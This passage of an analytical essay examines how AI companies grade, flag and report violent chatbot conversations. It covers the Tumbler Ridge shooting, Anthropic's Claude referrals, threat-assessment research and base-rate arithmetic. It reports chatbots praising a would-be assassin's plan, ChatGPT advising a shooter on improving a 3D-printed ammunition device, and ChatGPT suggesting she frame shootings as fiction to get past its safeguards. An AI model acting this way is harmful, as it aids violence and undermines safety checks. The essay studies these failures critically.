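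Ayres and Balkin's approach is the most workable for civil claims because it relies on facts that evidence can establish, such as the design of the app and the warnings its makers had received. It cannot show that a chatbot committed solicitation, because that offence is defined by purpose, and replacing purpose with reasonable care creates a different offence. The lawyer Jay Edelson, who represents the parents of a teenager who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT, compares such cases with that of Michelle Carter, whom a Massachusetts court convicted after she urged her boyfriend to kill himself. Carter's offence was involuntary manslaughter, which requires reckless conduct but not an intention to kill, so the comparison is stronger than it first appears. It is still limited because a chatbot, unlike Carter, is not a human speaker.

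### Agreeing, praising and supplying means

A company grading its chatbot's replies doesn't have to choose among these theories. It is judging whether the model should have produced the reply, and it can retrain the model without proving that anyone had a guilty mind. But it does need a separate label for each kind of help, because a reply can contain one without the others.

*Agreeing* means accepting what the user has proposed, as Sarai did when Chail asked about going earlier. As with Davis's "Good", the grader needs the proposal that the reply answers, which may be several days old in a long conversation. It can identify "That would be fine" on 22 December as alarming only if it also has information about who the target was.

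*Praising a plan* goes further because the reply approves of the crime. The grader should distinguish it from praising the user. "I'm impressed" was a poor response when Chail called himself an assassin, but he had not yet said whom he meant to kill. Dadig's account of ChatGPT includes general praise of this kind but no plan. Using one label for both kinds of praise would make Dadig's conversations look more like Chail's than the evidence supports.

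*Supplying means* covers information or other practical help that would make the crime easier. Tone hardly matters here, because a cold, factual answer about when a building is crowded can help a gunman more than admiration can. Sarai's compliments gave Chail very little he could use. His journal mentions that Sarai had said his target would be at a castle, but this was at most a vague guess about the Queen's whereabouts. A grader should judge such a statement by how specific and useful it is, and by whether the user had already revealed what he wanted it for.

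Some bad replies fit none of these labels. When Chail asked whether he was delusional, Sarai reassured him. That reply may have removed a reason to seek treatment, but it contained no approval of a crime or help with one. A policy about violence would therefore need to be paired with one about users who seem to be losing touch with reality.

The grader should also record discouragement, without letting it cancel out encouragement. An average score for Sarai's replies might be neutral, because the chatbot told Chail to live but also called his plan wise. The company would do better to keep the first kind of reply and train the model not to give the second.

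## Tumbler Ridge: a flagged account that was not reported

In June 2025, OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account after its software flagged the account and staff reviewed it. The company did not tell the police. About eight months later, she attacked a school in British Columbia. OpenAI's staff had to judge whether a user was dangerous, whereas Jaswant Chail's case was mainly about how a chatbot should have answered.

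On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and brother at home in the small town of Tumbler Ridge. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports eight victims. Hitchins (2026) counts nine dead in *Tumbler Ridge RCMP detachment updates on shooting investigation*, presumably including Van Rootselaar.

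### What OpenAI saw in June 2025

OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the case called for a *referral*, meaning a report to the police on the company's own initiative. They found that she had broken the rules, but the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold".

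O'Leary did not describe what Van Rootselaar had written. The Wall Street Journal reported that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence and that staff debated calling the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). People suing OpenAI allege that its software flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that safety staff recommended a referral, and that the company's leaders vetoed it. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) also quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who called it "absolutely false" that the global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, took part in the decision. Kwon's denial does not settle whether the investigators wanted to call the police.

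The alleged flag for "attack planning" does not contradict O'Leary's letter. The phrase may just be the name of a category in the software, and a grader's choice of category shows only that a text resembles others in it. The reviewers had to decide whether this user was planning an attack. The allegation about the veto is more serious, because it would mean that the people who knew the case best had reached the opposite conclusion.

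After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but discovered this account only after her name became public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the first account.

### From a flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, describes how a conversation can reach the police. The process may have been different in June 2025, but the stages help to show where the decision went wrong:

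| Stage | Who or what decides | Question | The June 2025 account |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flag** | Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other software | Could this activity break the rules or signal harm? | Flagged |
| **Human review** | Trained staff, who look at the surrounding conversation and at behaviour over time | Did the user break the rules, and might they carry out violence? | Banned for breaking the rules |
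| **Escalation** | Investigators using structured criteria, with mental health and behavioural experts for difficult cases | How serious is the overall risk? | Disputed: the plaintiffs say safety staff recommended a referral |
| **Referral** | The company | Is there an imminent and credible risk of harm to others? | Not referred |

The software can use a low threshold because people check its flags before anything happens to the user. A ban needs more evidence than a flag, but the user can appeal it. OpenAI describes no appeal against a report to the police, and a user who doesn't know about the report could hardly appeal. So there are good reasons to require more evidence for a report than for a ban, and it is consistent to ban someone without reporting them.

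Unlike a grader that receives one message, OpenAI's reviewers can also consider the whole conversation and patterns over time. But they see only accounts that the software flags or that someone links to an earlier user. O'Leary promised to improve detection of returning users and to reassess the software's thresholds periodically.

### Target, means and timing

OpenAI has since made its referral criteria more flexible. O'Leary wrote that they now account for users who are planning violence but never mention its "target, means, and timing" to ChatGPT. This suggests that reviewers previously looked for all three, so someone who wrote at length about shootings without naming a school, a weapon or a date could fail to meet the criteria. She added that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today.

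That assurance is weaker than it sounds because everyone at OpenAI now knows what happened. A fairer test would be to remove the identifying details from the file, mix it with similar files from users who never hurt anyone, and give them all to reviewers who had not heard of the case. This would also show how many harmless users the reviewers would report.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", which apparently means before the attack. In that case, the new criteria could have helped only if someone had applied them to old cases, and she does not mention any such review. A company that changes its threshold could re-examine the accounts it has recently banned for violence, since they are far fewer than all its users and reviewers have already found them worrying.

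The wording also changed, from imminent *planning*, which might appear in a text, to imminent *risk*, which is a judgment about a person. But OpenAI kept the word "imminent", and in June the attack was eight months away. In *Hess v. Indiana*, the US Supreme Court did not consider even "later" imminent. If OpenAI would refer the account now, its reviewers must be using the word much more loosely than a court would. A grader given the same policy text might apply the legal meaning and not refer it.

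### Why the legal tests answer a different question

Judges use requirements such as imminence or a particular crime to decide when the state may punish someone for speaking. As a result, some dangerous people go free, which Justice Kagan openly accepted in *Counterman*.

A referral prompts the police to find out more and doesn't punish anyone by itself, so a company has less reason to wait for evidence that would justify a conviction. The difference is clearest in incitement law's imminence test, which protects speech when there is still time for argument or for the police to step in. A warning is useful because the police can use that time. A report in June would have given them eight months to act, while a report on the morning of 10 February might have given them minutes.

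The true-threat test would have been even less helpful, because no one at the school was party to the conversation. Typing a plan into ChatGPT does not threaten the intended victims, and Burger's alleged confiding in a sympathiser was similarly hard to describe as a threat to concertgoers. A lawyer could correctly conclude that Van Rootselaar had threatened nobody and still not know whether she was going to kill.

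OpenAI may have a legal reason for its emphasis on imminence. The US Stored Communications Act restricts what some online services may disclose, but it lets them give messages to the authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. O'Leary did not mention the Act, and in December a judge found that OpenAI had not shown that it applies to ChatGPT. A cautious company might still write its policy to fit the emergency exception in case the Act does apply.

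Specific details such as a named school or a date are still useful evidence because they make a plan more believable, as the date of a real concert did in Burger's case. But requiring them is a mistake, since a person can plan an attack carefully without explaining it to a chatbot.

### Making a threat and posing one

*Threat assessment* is the professional practice of judging whether a person is moving towards violence, whether or not they have threatened anyone. Robert Fein, a psychologist, and Bryan Vossekuil of the US Secret Service helped develop it in the 1990s. They distinguished between making a threat and posing one. Many people who make threats never intend to act on them, and some of the most dangerous people make none.

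The forensic psychiatrist Park Dietz and colleagues had tested part of this idea in two studies published in 1991. One, *Threatening and Otherwise Inappropriate Letters to Hollywood Celebrities*, used letters from a security consultant's files to compare 107 writers who had tried to meet the celebrity with 107 who had not. Threats in the letters were not associated with trying to meet the celebrity. Those who tried were more likely to have written over a long period, posted letters from more than one place and expressed a wish to meet.

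Their second study compared 43 people who had approached a member of the US Congress with 43 who had only written. People who had sent threats were significantly less likely to approach than those whose letters were strange or disturbing in other ways. This may be because someone who plans to turn up in person has a reason not to alarm the guards.

However, Dietz and colleagues studied approaches, and many people who approach a celebrity want affection or an autograph. The researchers also chose equal numbers of letter writers who did and did not approach, so their samples cannot show how likely a typical letter writer is to approach.

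In *Assassination in the United States* (1999), Fein and Vossekuil studied all 83 people known to have attacked a prominent person in the United States, or approached one in order to attack, since 1949. They read investigators' files and interviewed some of the attackers. Fewer than one in ten had sent a direct threat to the target or the police, but many had told relatives, friends or colleagues what they were thinking, or had written about it in a journal. The attackers had often prepared in similar ways, such as choosing between targets, getting a weapon and visiting the place where they planned to attack, though they did not fit a single profile.

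This is strong evidence that a rule requiring a direct threat would miss most assassins. It is weaker evidence about whom to report, because Fein and Vossekuil had no comparison group of people who wrote dark journal entries and bought guns but harmed nobody. Dietz and colleagues had a comparison group but were not studying violence. A company could not use either study to derive a formula for deciding which accounts to refer.

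A later study by the Secret Service and the US Department of Education (Vossekuil et al., 2002) found a similar pattern in 37 school attacks, although teenagers who attack schools also differ from assassins. Only about one attacker in six had directly threatened the target beforehand, but in about four attacks out of five at least one other person, usually a friend, schoolmate or sibling, knew that the attacker was considering or planning it. Attackers may now tell a chatbot what they would once have told a friend, and the company that runs the chatbot can read those messages.

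A threat assessor who received Van Rootselaar's conversations would have treated them as a reason to look further. The assessor would want to know whether she had access to guns, whether she had recently lost something important, and what her family and teachers had noticed. The response might then be treatment or the removal of weapons from the house, without any criminal charge. OpenAI could not check most of this, but local police, mental health services, firearms regulators and schools could have. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports the company's argument that the cases belong in Canada because they involve these same institutions.

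### The argument for reporting sooner

The research on attackers supports a lower threshold, because people who pose a threat often do not state a target, method and date. A company also sees only a small part of a user's life. If it waits until the chat alone proves that someone is dangerous, it will fail to report cases in which one more fact, such as a recent gun purchase, would have convinced the police.

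Banning a user is a poor substitute for reporting them. A ban may stop a chatbot from helping with an attack, but it leaves the person just as dangerous, and the company may lose its only view of what they are planning. The ban warned Van Rootselaar but no one else. She returned under another account, and OpenAI says she later announced that she would switch to a different AI model.

According to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026), British Columbia's government claims in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". The RCMP is Canada's national police force and also polices Tumbler Ridge. Nobody has shown that the claim is true. It depends on what officers would have found in the summer of 2025 and what the law would have let them do about it. But a warning that might save eight lives is worth giving even if it isn't certain to work.

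### The argument against

The main difficulty is the low base rate. O'Leary says hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's products. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 500 million users and that 500 of them are planning serious violence. If the software flags 90% of those 500 and only 0.1% of everyone else, it produces 450 correct flags and about 500,000 false ones. If reviewers then dismiss 99% of the false flags and none of the correct ones, the police receive about 5,450 reports, of which roughly one in twelve concerns a real plan.

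Whether that ratio is acceptable depends largely on what the police do with a report. A conversation with a trained officer and a parent may be tolerable for eleven innocent families, but an armed visit is not, and a mistaken report can end in an arrest. Too many reports can also make the important ones harder to spot, as the Secret Service found when it told agents to treat every "8647" as a possible threat.

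People who are frightened by their own violent thoughts might also stop confiding in a chatbot that could report them. OpenAI says ChatGPT recommended professional help to Van Rootselaar more than 500 times, and it cannot give that advice to someone who has stopped using it. There is no good evidence yet on how many users a stricter policy would cause to leave.

These objections apply most strongly to reporting people for alarming language alone, and the letters that Dietz and colleagues studied are another reason not to do so. They apply less to reports based on evidence of behaviour, such as getting a weapon, researching a particular building, or returning after a ban to ask the same questions. OpenAI was right to stop expecting a target, a method and a date. It would do better to replace the word "imminent" with descriptions of what its reviewers should look for, and to test those descriptions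 on old cases.

### Did OpenAI have a duty to warn?

Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in April 2026, accusing OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. Teachers, students and the school's principal filed more in September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that there were 30 new suits and that the province's premier blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation. The province sued on 21 September.

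OpenAI first asked the court to send the cases to British Columbia. In a motion reported on 7 December, it also argued that it had no legal duty to tell the police. It denied having the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient makes "a serious threat against a readily identifiable person".

That duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill an easily identifiable young woman, and he later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. If Van Rootselaar identified no victim in June, OpenAI has a fairly strong argument that even a therapist would have had no such duty. A court could still find a duty on another basis. O'Leary's statement that the company would refer the account today does not settle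 what the law required in 2025.

*Tarasoff* also complicates British Columbia's claim about one telephone call. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the patient but released him because he seemed rational.

OpenAI also says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times. That is relevant to whether the chatbot helped her, but it makes the company's decision not to call the police harder to defend, because a person who keeps asking after that many refusals is unusually persistent. How much this matters depends on what she was asking for and how many of the refusals came before the ban. The refusals also don't excuse a harmful answer. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT called an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer "super cute" and later advised her on improving it.

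On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chat logs sealed as a whole, allowing only narrow redactions, and ordered the parties to file the amended complaints publicly on 8 December, which will let the public check more of this account. Hitchins reported in July that the RCMP's investigation was still "active and ongoing", and OpenAI later cited that investigation when it tried to keep the logs secret. Until investigators or a court make findings, the account of what happened inside OpenAI rests mainly on the company's statements, press reports and allegations not tested at trial.

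### Canada's bill

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The bill would require a chatbot service to interrupt the conversation at once if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service with a human available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) calls this "almost certainly a direct response" to Tumbler Ridge, and expects any new rules to be several years away.

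The trigger has a weakness similar to that of OpenAI's old threshold, because a user can describe a shooting without expressing an intention to carry one out, especially if she presents it as fiction. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to describe mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical to get round its safeguards.

The bill would not oblige companies to report users to the police. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*, they would have to describe any procedure for doing so and disclose how often they use it. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, as The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports.

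Critics fear that companies will report too much rather than too little. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy …* objects to AI companies becoming intermediaries between users and the police, and warns about the incentives created by unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue. The bill contains no duty to report, so lawsuits like those over Tumbler Ridge may put more pressure on companies to report. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement tabled in October, lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable search among the rights the bill could affect.

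Publishing the number of reports would be an improvement, but a company could double that number by catching more planned attacks or by frightening more innocent people. The company would need to learn what the police found to know which had happened.

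## Arrests over private text: a Claude user's “diary” and school monitoring

Families are suing OpenAI because it banned Jesse Van Rootselaar without calling the police. In September 2026, Anthropic did report a user, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, who had written to its chatbot Claude about shooting up a sheriff's office. Deputies arrested her at home. She faces a felony charge for making a written threat, although published accounts don't mention her sending it to another person.

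### Two messages, twenty hours apart

Dellinger (2026), in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*, quotes the messages from press accounts of the arrest report. At 5:10 a.m. on Saturday 26 September, the woman allegedly wrote that she was going to shoot up "the sheriff's" right now. At 1:07 the next morning she wrote, "This is 100% last chance I'm done", said she had got a new gun that day, and swore at whoever she was addressing.

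According to Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, investigators wrote that Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content. The software passed the woman's messages to human reviewers because of their severity, and the reviewers told law enforcement. The sheriff, Carmine Marceno, says she later explained that she uses AI like a "diary". Court records list a charge dated 30 September, which carries up to 15 years in prison. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment for 2 November. The charge was still pending in the latest reports.

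The messages deserved a reviewer's attention because they named a target and mentioned a weapon. But almost 20 hours after announcing an attack "right now", she had not carried one out, which makes the first message look more like venting than a plan. "Last chance" sounds like an ultimatum, but the published quotations don't include any of Claude's replies, so a reader can't tell whether she was giving it to the sheriff, to Claude or to someone else.

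Reporting her was still defensible, because the police could find out whether she had a new gun and Anthropic could not. Whether typing the messages was a crime is a separate question.

### Anthropic's rules on disclosure

Anthropic has published more than one standard for giving users' information to the police. Its privacy policy, in force since 10 September, allows disclosure that Anthropic believes in good faith is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". Its support page on government requests describes a narrower exception for emergencies that may result in "imminent physical harm or death" and that prompt disclosure may avert.

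The privacy policy therefore covers damage to property and does not require imminence. A message about burning down an empty warehouse next month might qualify under the policy but not under the exception. The exception appears on a page about requests from governments, so it may not limit what Anthropic reports on its own initiative.

Anthropic's statistics have a similar gap. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) quotes the technology site Tom's Hardware, which found that Anthropic's report for the second half of 2025 lists zero emergency requests from law enforcement. The report does not count referrals that Anthropic makes unprompted, so a reader could easily take the zero as evidence that there were none.

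In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) does not object to Anthropic's reporting the woman, but he complains that the policies leave out who decides, how quickly, by what threshold, and what happens to the conversations that reviewers reject. The criticism is fair because users cannot judge whether the company followed its procedure without knowing what it is.

### Words that another person may view

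Florida Statute 836.10 makes it a crime to send, post or transmit a written or electronic message that threatens death, injury, a mass shooting or terrorism. TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026) notes that the person must also do so in a way that someone else may view. The statute does not require that the target receive the threat or that anyone read it.

Most defendants charged under this law have clearly chosen an audience. In January 2026 an 18-year-old student posted a photograph of herself with text saying she was about to shoot up her school. She admitted posting it and said she was frustrated over a dress code violation, according to the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office's *Aveda Institute Student Arrested for Written Threats to Commit a Mass Shooting* (2026). The Florida Department of Law Enforcement's *Virginia Woman Arrested for Making Threats to Florida Officials*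 (2026) describes letters sent to a state representative, a sheriff's employee and a judge that threatened to assault and kill them.

The condition about viewing dates from 2018. Before then, the statute required the writer to send the threat to the person threatened or a relative. In 2016 a Florida appeals court ruled in favour of a boy who had tweeted about shooting up his school, because he had not sent the tweets to anyone he threatened. After the school shooting in Parkland, legislators extended the statute to cover threats of mass shootings that other people could see.

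The woman in Bonita Springs transmitted her words when her device sent them to Anthropic's computers. Claude is not a person, but Anthropic's human reviewers could and did view her messages. These facts satisfy a literal reading of the law.

The literal reading would also cover a diary in an online notes app if the app's engineers could open the file. A sentence that would be lawful in a paper notebook would be a felony in the app, even if the writer expected privacy in both. A court could instead require that the writer, in choosing how to send the words, expected a person to see them. That reading fits the history better, because legislators were responding to public posts.

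The recklessness rule from *Counterman* gives her another defence. Prosecutors would have to show that she was aware others might take her words as threatening violence. If she believed that only software would process them, she would have lacked that awareness. Prosecutors could point to the privacy policy, but its publication does not prove that she had read it.

Marceno warned after the arrest that "you are never truly anonymous". But someone can know that her account is in her name and still assume that nobody is reading what she writes.

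### Diaries, drawings and therapists

American courts have protected violent writing and drawings that people kept to themselves. In *Porter v. Ascension Parish School Board* (2004), a 14-year-old in Louisiana had drawn his school under attack. The drawing stayed at home for two years, and only people living there saw it, until his younger brother took the sketchpad to school. A federal appeals court held that the drawing was not a true threat because the boy had not knowingly communicated it, and its accidental exposure did not change that.

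The result was different in *Doe v. Pulaski County Special School District* (2002). A boy in Arkansas wrote a letter about raping and murdering his former girlfriend. He kept it in his bedroom but let a friend read it, and the friend later took it and gave it to her. Another appeals court held that the boy had communicated the threat because he had shown the letter to someone who might well tell her about it.

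A conversation with Claude falls between these cases. Unlike a sketchpad, Claude is a service that replies, and the woman sent her words to it from her house, but she may not have deliberately shown them to any person. Jake Baker's emails do not settle the question either, because he was writing to another person.

Courts have been reluctant to convict patients for what they tell a therapist, even though these patients chose to confide in another person. In *People v. Felix* (2001), a California court overturned a man's conviction for threatening a former girlfriend because there was no evidence that he meant his therapist to pass the threat on. In *United States v. Hayes* (2000), a postal worker had told his therapists that he wanted to kill his supervisor. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the charge because the therapists, although they could warn the supervisor, could not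 testify about what their patient had told them in confidence.

That protection depends on confidentiality. In *United States v. Auster* (2008), another appeals court let prosecutors use a patient's threats because he already knew that his therapist would report them to the people he was threatening. Anthropic's privacy policy may give users similar notice, but Auster's therapists had told him they would report his threats, which is better evidence of what he knew than a clause in a policy.

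The separation between warning and testifying in *Hayes* is attractive because it lets someone protect the victim without supplying the evidence for a conviction. That separation doesn't exist for chatbots, because when Anthropic reports a user, it gives the police both the warning and the words that prosecutors may charge as the crime.

### Threats against Anthropic itself

Anthropic also reports users who threaten its own staff. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), police records obtained by the San Francisco Standard show at least nine reports to the city's police in 2026 about threats to Anthropic's executives and employees. Five of the threats were made in conversations with Claude or customer support. Anthropic gave the police identifying details in all five cases, even when its security staff doubted the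 threat was credible.

In a similar case in South Korea, police in Namyangju, near Seoul, say they went to a man's home to check for explosives after receiving information from the FBI (New Vision, *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot*, 2026). The Korean journalist 김 (2026) adds in *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* that a special operations unit stood by and that the man had been annoyed by one of Claude's answers.

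| Case in 2026 | What the user wrote | What staff or police thought | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| **June, Oklahoma** | He would come to the office with his pistol | Credible, because a background check found past violence, though Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma | He kept his account |
| **July, San Francisco** | The user would take 20 pounds of plastic explosive to the office that afternoon | Not credible, because no attack had occurred | Unclear whether police arrested anyone |
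| **August, San Francisco** | He had bought a rifle and had chief executive Dario Amodei "in his sights" | An employee was not worried for his own safety but wanted a record | Anthropic banned him; police had not arrested him by early September |
| **November, South Korea** | He would blow up the headquarters and send explosives by freight | No danger, after police searched for explosives | Police closed the case on the spot |

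Several of these users would have trouble arguing that they were keeping a diary. At least two of them wanted a human to read their words. The man in Oklahoma was writing in a support chat, trying to reach a human agent about a refund, which is much like sending the company a letter. The July user told Claude to call 911 and pass the message on.

The assessment of the July threat relied on hindsight, because Anthropic reported the user the day after the supposed bombing, when its analyst could already see that nothing had happened. The delays in the other cases would also have given a serious attacker plenty of time to act. Brinsa notes that in the August case the user wrote on a Friday afternoon and Anthropic told the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. In South Korea, eight days passed between the message and the visit.

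These reports may be more useful as a record than as an emergency measure. The American Prospect quotes Anthropic as saying that it tracks worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process". A record can show that someone is becoming more dangerous. Anthropic also has reason to be careful, since days after the August messages, guards in its lobby stopped a man who said that an executive would be killed. But an angry customer may not realise that one outburst could put his name in such a file. The company is also judging threats against itself, so it has less reason than an outsider to give the user the benefit of the doubt.

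### OpenAI's 200 referrals and a farmer in Brazil

On 30 October OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, and said they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that the company did not disclose which countries and agencies were involved, how many referrals concerned threats to particular people, how many led to arrests or charges, the figures for earlier quarters, or how many users or conversations the cases came from.

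This figure means little unless we also know what the police found, and the same is true of the counts that Canada's bill would make companies disclose. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not promised to include any of the missing figures.

OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. According to the police, the farmer spent about two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his son, who was eight, and about attacking officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

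Based on those dates, his detention began around 20 June, before the quarter started. His case is therefore apparently not one of the 200, though it may be a good example of what a referral can do.

His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, it is a serious omission. The replies could show that ChatGPT raised the idea of violence, that he was using it to write a story, or that he kept asking after it refused. The last would hurt his defence, so the complete conversation could help either side. The keylogger in James Burger's case could record only one side, but OpenAI presumably had both. A company that reports a user should include the replies with the user's messages.

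### Alerts about pupils

Schools were monitoring pupils' writing before AI companies began reporting chats. Many American districts pay companies such as Gaggle and Lightspeed to scan school-issued accounts and devices for signs of violence, self-harm or bullying. Educators say this has saved lives. In August 2025 the Associated Press published an investigation of the monitoring's mistakes.

In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl's friends had been teasing her about her tan and calling her Mexican, though she isn't. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote that they would kill all the Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged the comment on her school account, and police arrested her before the morning was over. Her mother says officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest and a psychological evaluation.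 Gaggle's chief executive said he wished the school had treated the incident as a "teachable moment".

In Florida, a girl joked about school shootings in a private story on Snapchat. The company's software detected the joke, Snapchat alerted the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours. Unlike the Claude user, both girls had written to other people, but those people knew them and could recognise a joke. Ofcom's guidance tells reviewers to consider that context.

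The Associated Press also obtained records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents there in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be false alarms. More than 200 of those came from homework. One former pupil said the software had flagged a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health".

A precision of about one-third may be acceptable if an alert usually leads to a talk with a counsellor, but not if it leads to an arrest. Some companies are trying milder responses. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. A parent often knows things about a child that a reviewer does not, although an alert will do little good if the parent is the intended victim.

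### One hundred plots in 100 million conversations

The Lawrence figures look bad, but software that searches only for planned attacks would have a far lower precision, because such plans are so much rarer than unhappy teenagers. Suppose a company scans 100 million conversations, and 100 of them contain real plots. Its software catches 99% of the plots and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other conversations:

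- 99% of 100 plots gives 99 correct flags.
- 0.1% of the 99,999,900 other conversations gives about 100,000 false ones.

About one flag in 1,000 is real, even though the software wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless conversations. Catching the last plot would barely change that ratio. Cutting the rate of false flags to 0.01% would help much more, but would still leave about 100 false flags for every real one.

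Human reviewers can remove most of the false flags, because they can recognise a film quotation, a chapter of a thriller or an obvious joke, and can read the surrounding messages. At five minutes each, 100,000 flags would take about 8,300 hours to review, or a year's work for four or five people. If the 100 million conversations took place in one day, the company would need more than 1,000 reviewers to keep up.

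Accuracy is the harder problem. Even if the reviewers dismiss 99% of the false flags and keep every real one, only about one report in eleven is real, roughly the same ratio as in the Tumbler Ridge illustration. For half the reports to be real, the reviewers would have to dismiss 99.9% of the false flags and still keep every real one.

People often miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reading a conversation is a different task, so the figures don't carry over directly, but a reviewer who has dismissed several hundred novelists in a row could easily dismiss the next person too.

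But fear of blame pushes reviewers toward reporting. After Tumbler Ridge, no reviewer wants to be the one who closed the file on someone who later kills, while a reviewer who reports a joke may never learn how the report harmed the person who made it. Anthropic reported threats that its own staff doubted, which is consistent with this pressure, although any employer might report a bomb threat as a precaution. A company could counteract the pressure by following up on its referrals and showing reviewers the results, including which referrals were mistaken.

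Reviewers also cannot catch a plot that the software missed, or learn facts that the user did not type, such as whether the woman in Florida really had a new gun. The police had to go and ask, and what happened to the user then depended on them. In Namyangju, officers found no explosives, heard the man's explanation and left. In Florida, deputies arrested the woman, and a court must now decide whether she had threatened anyone.
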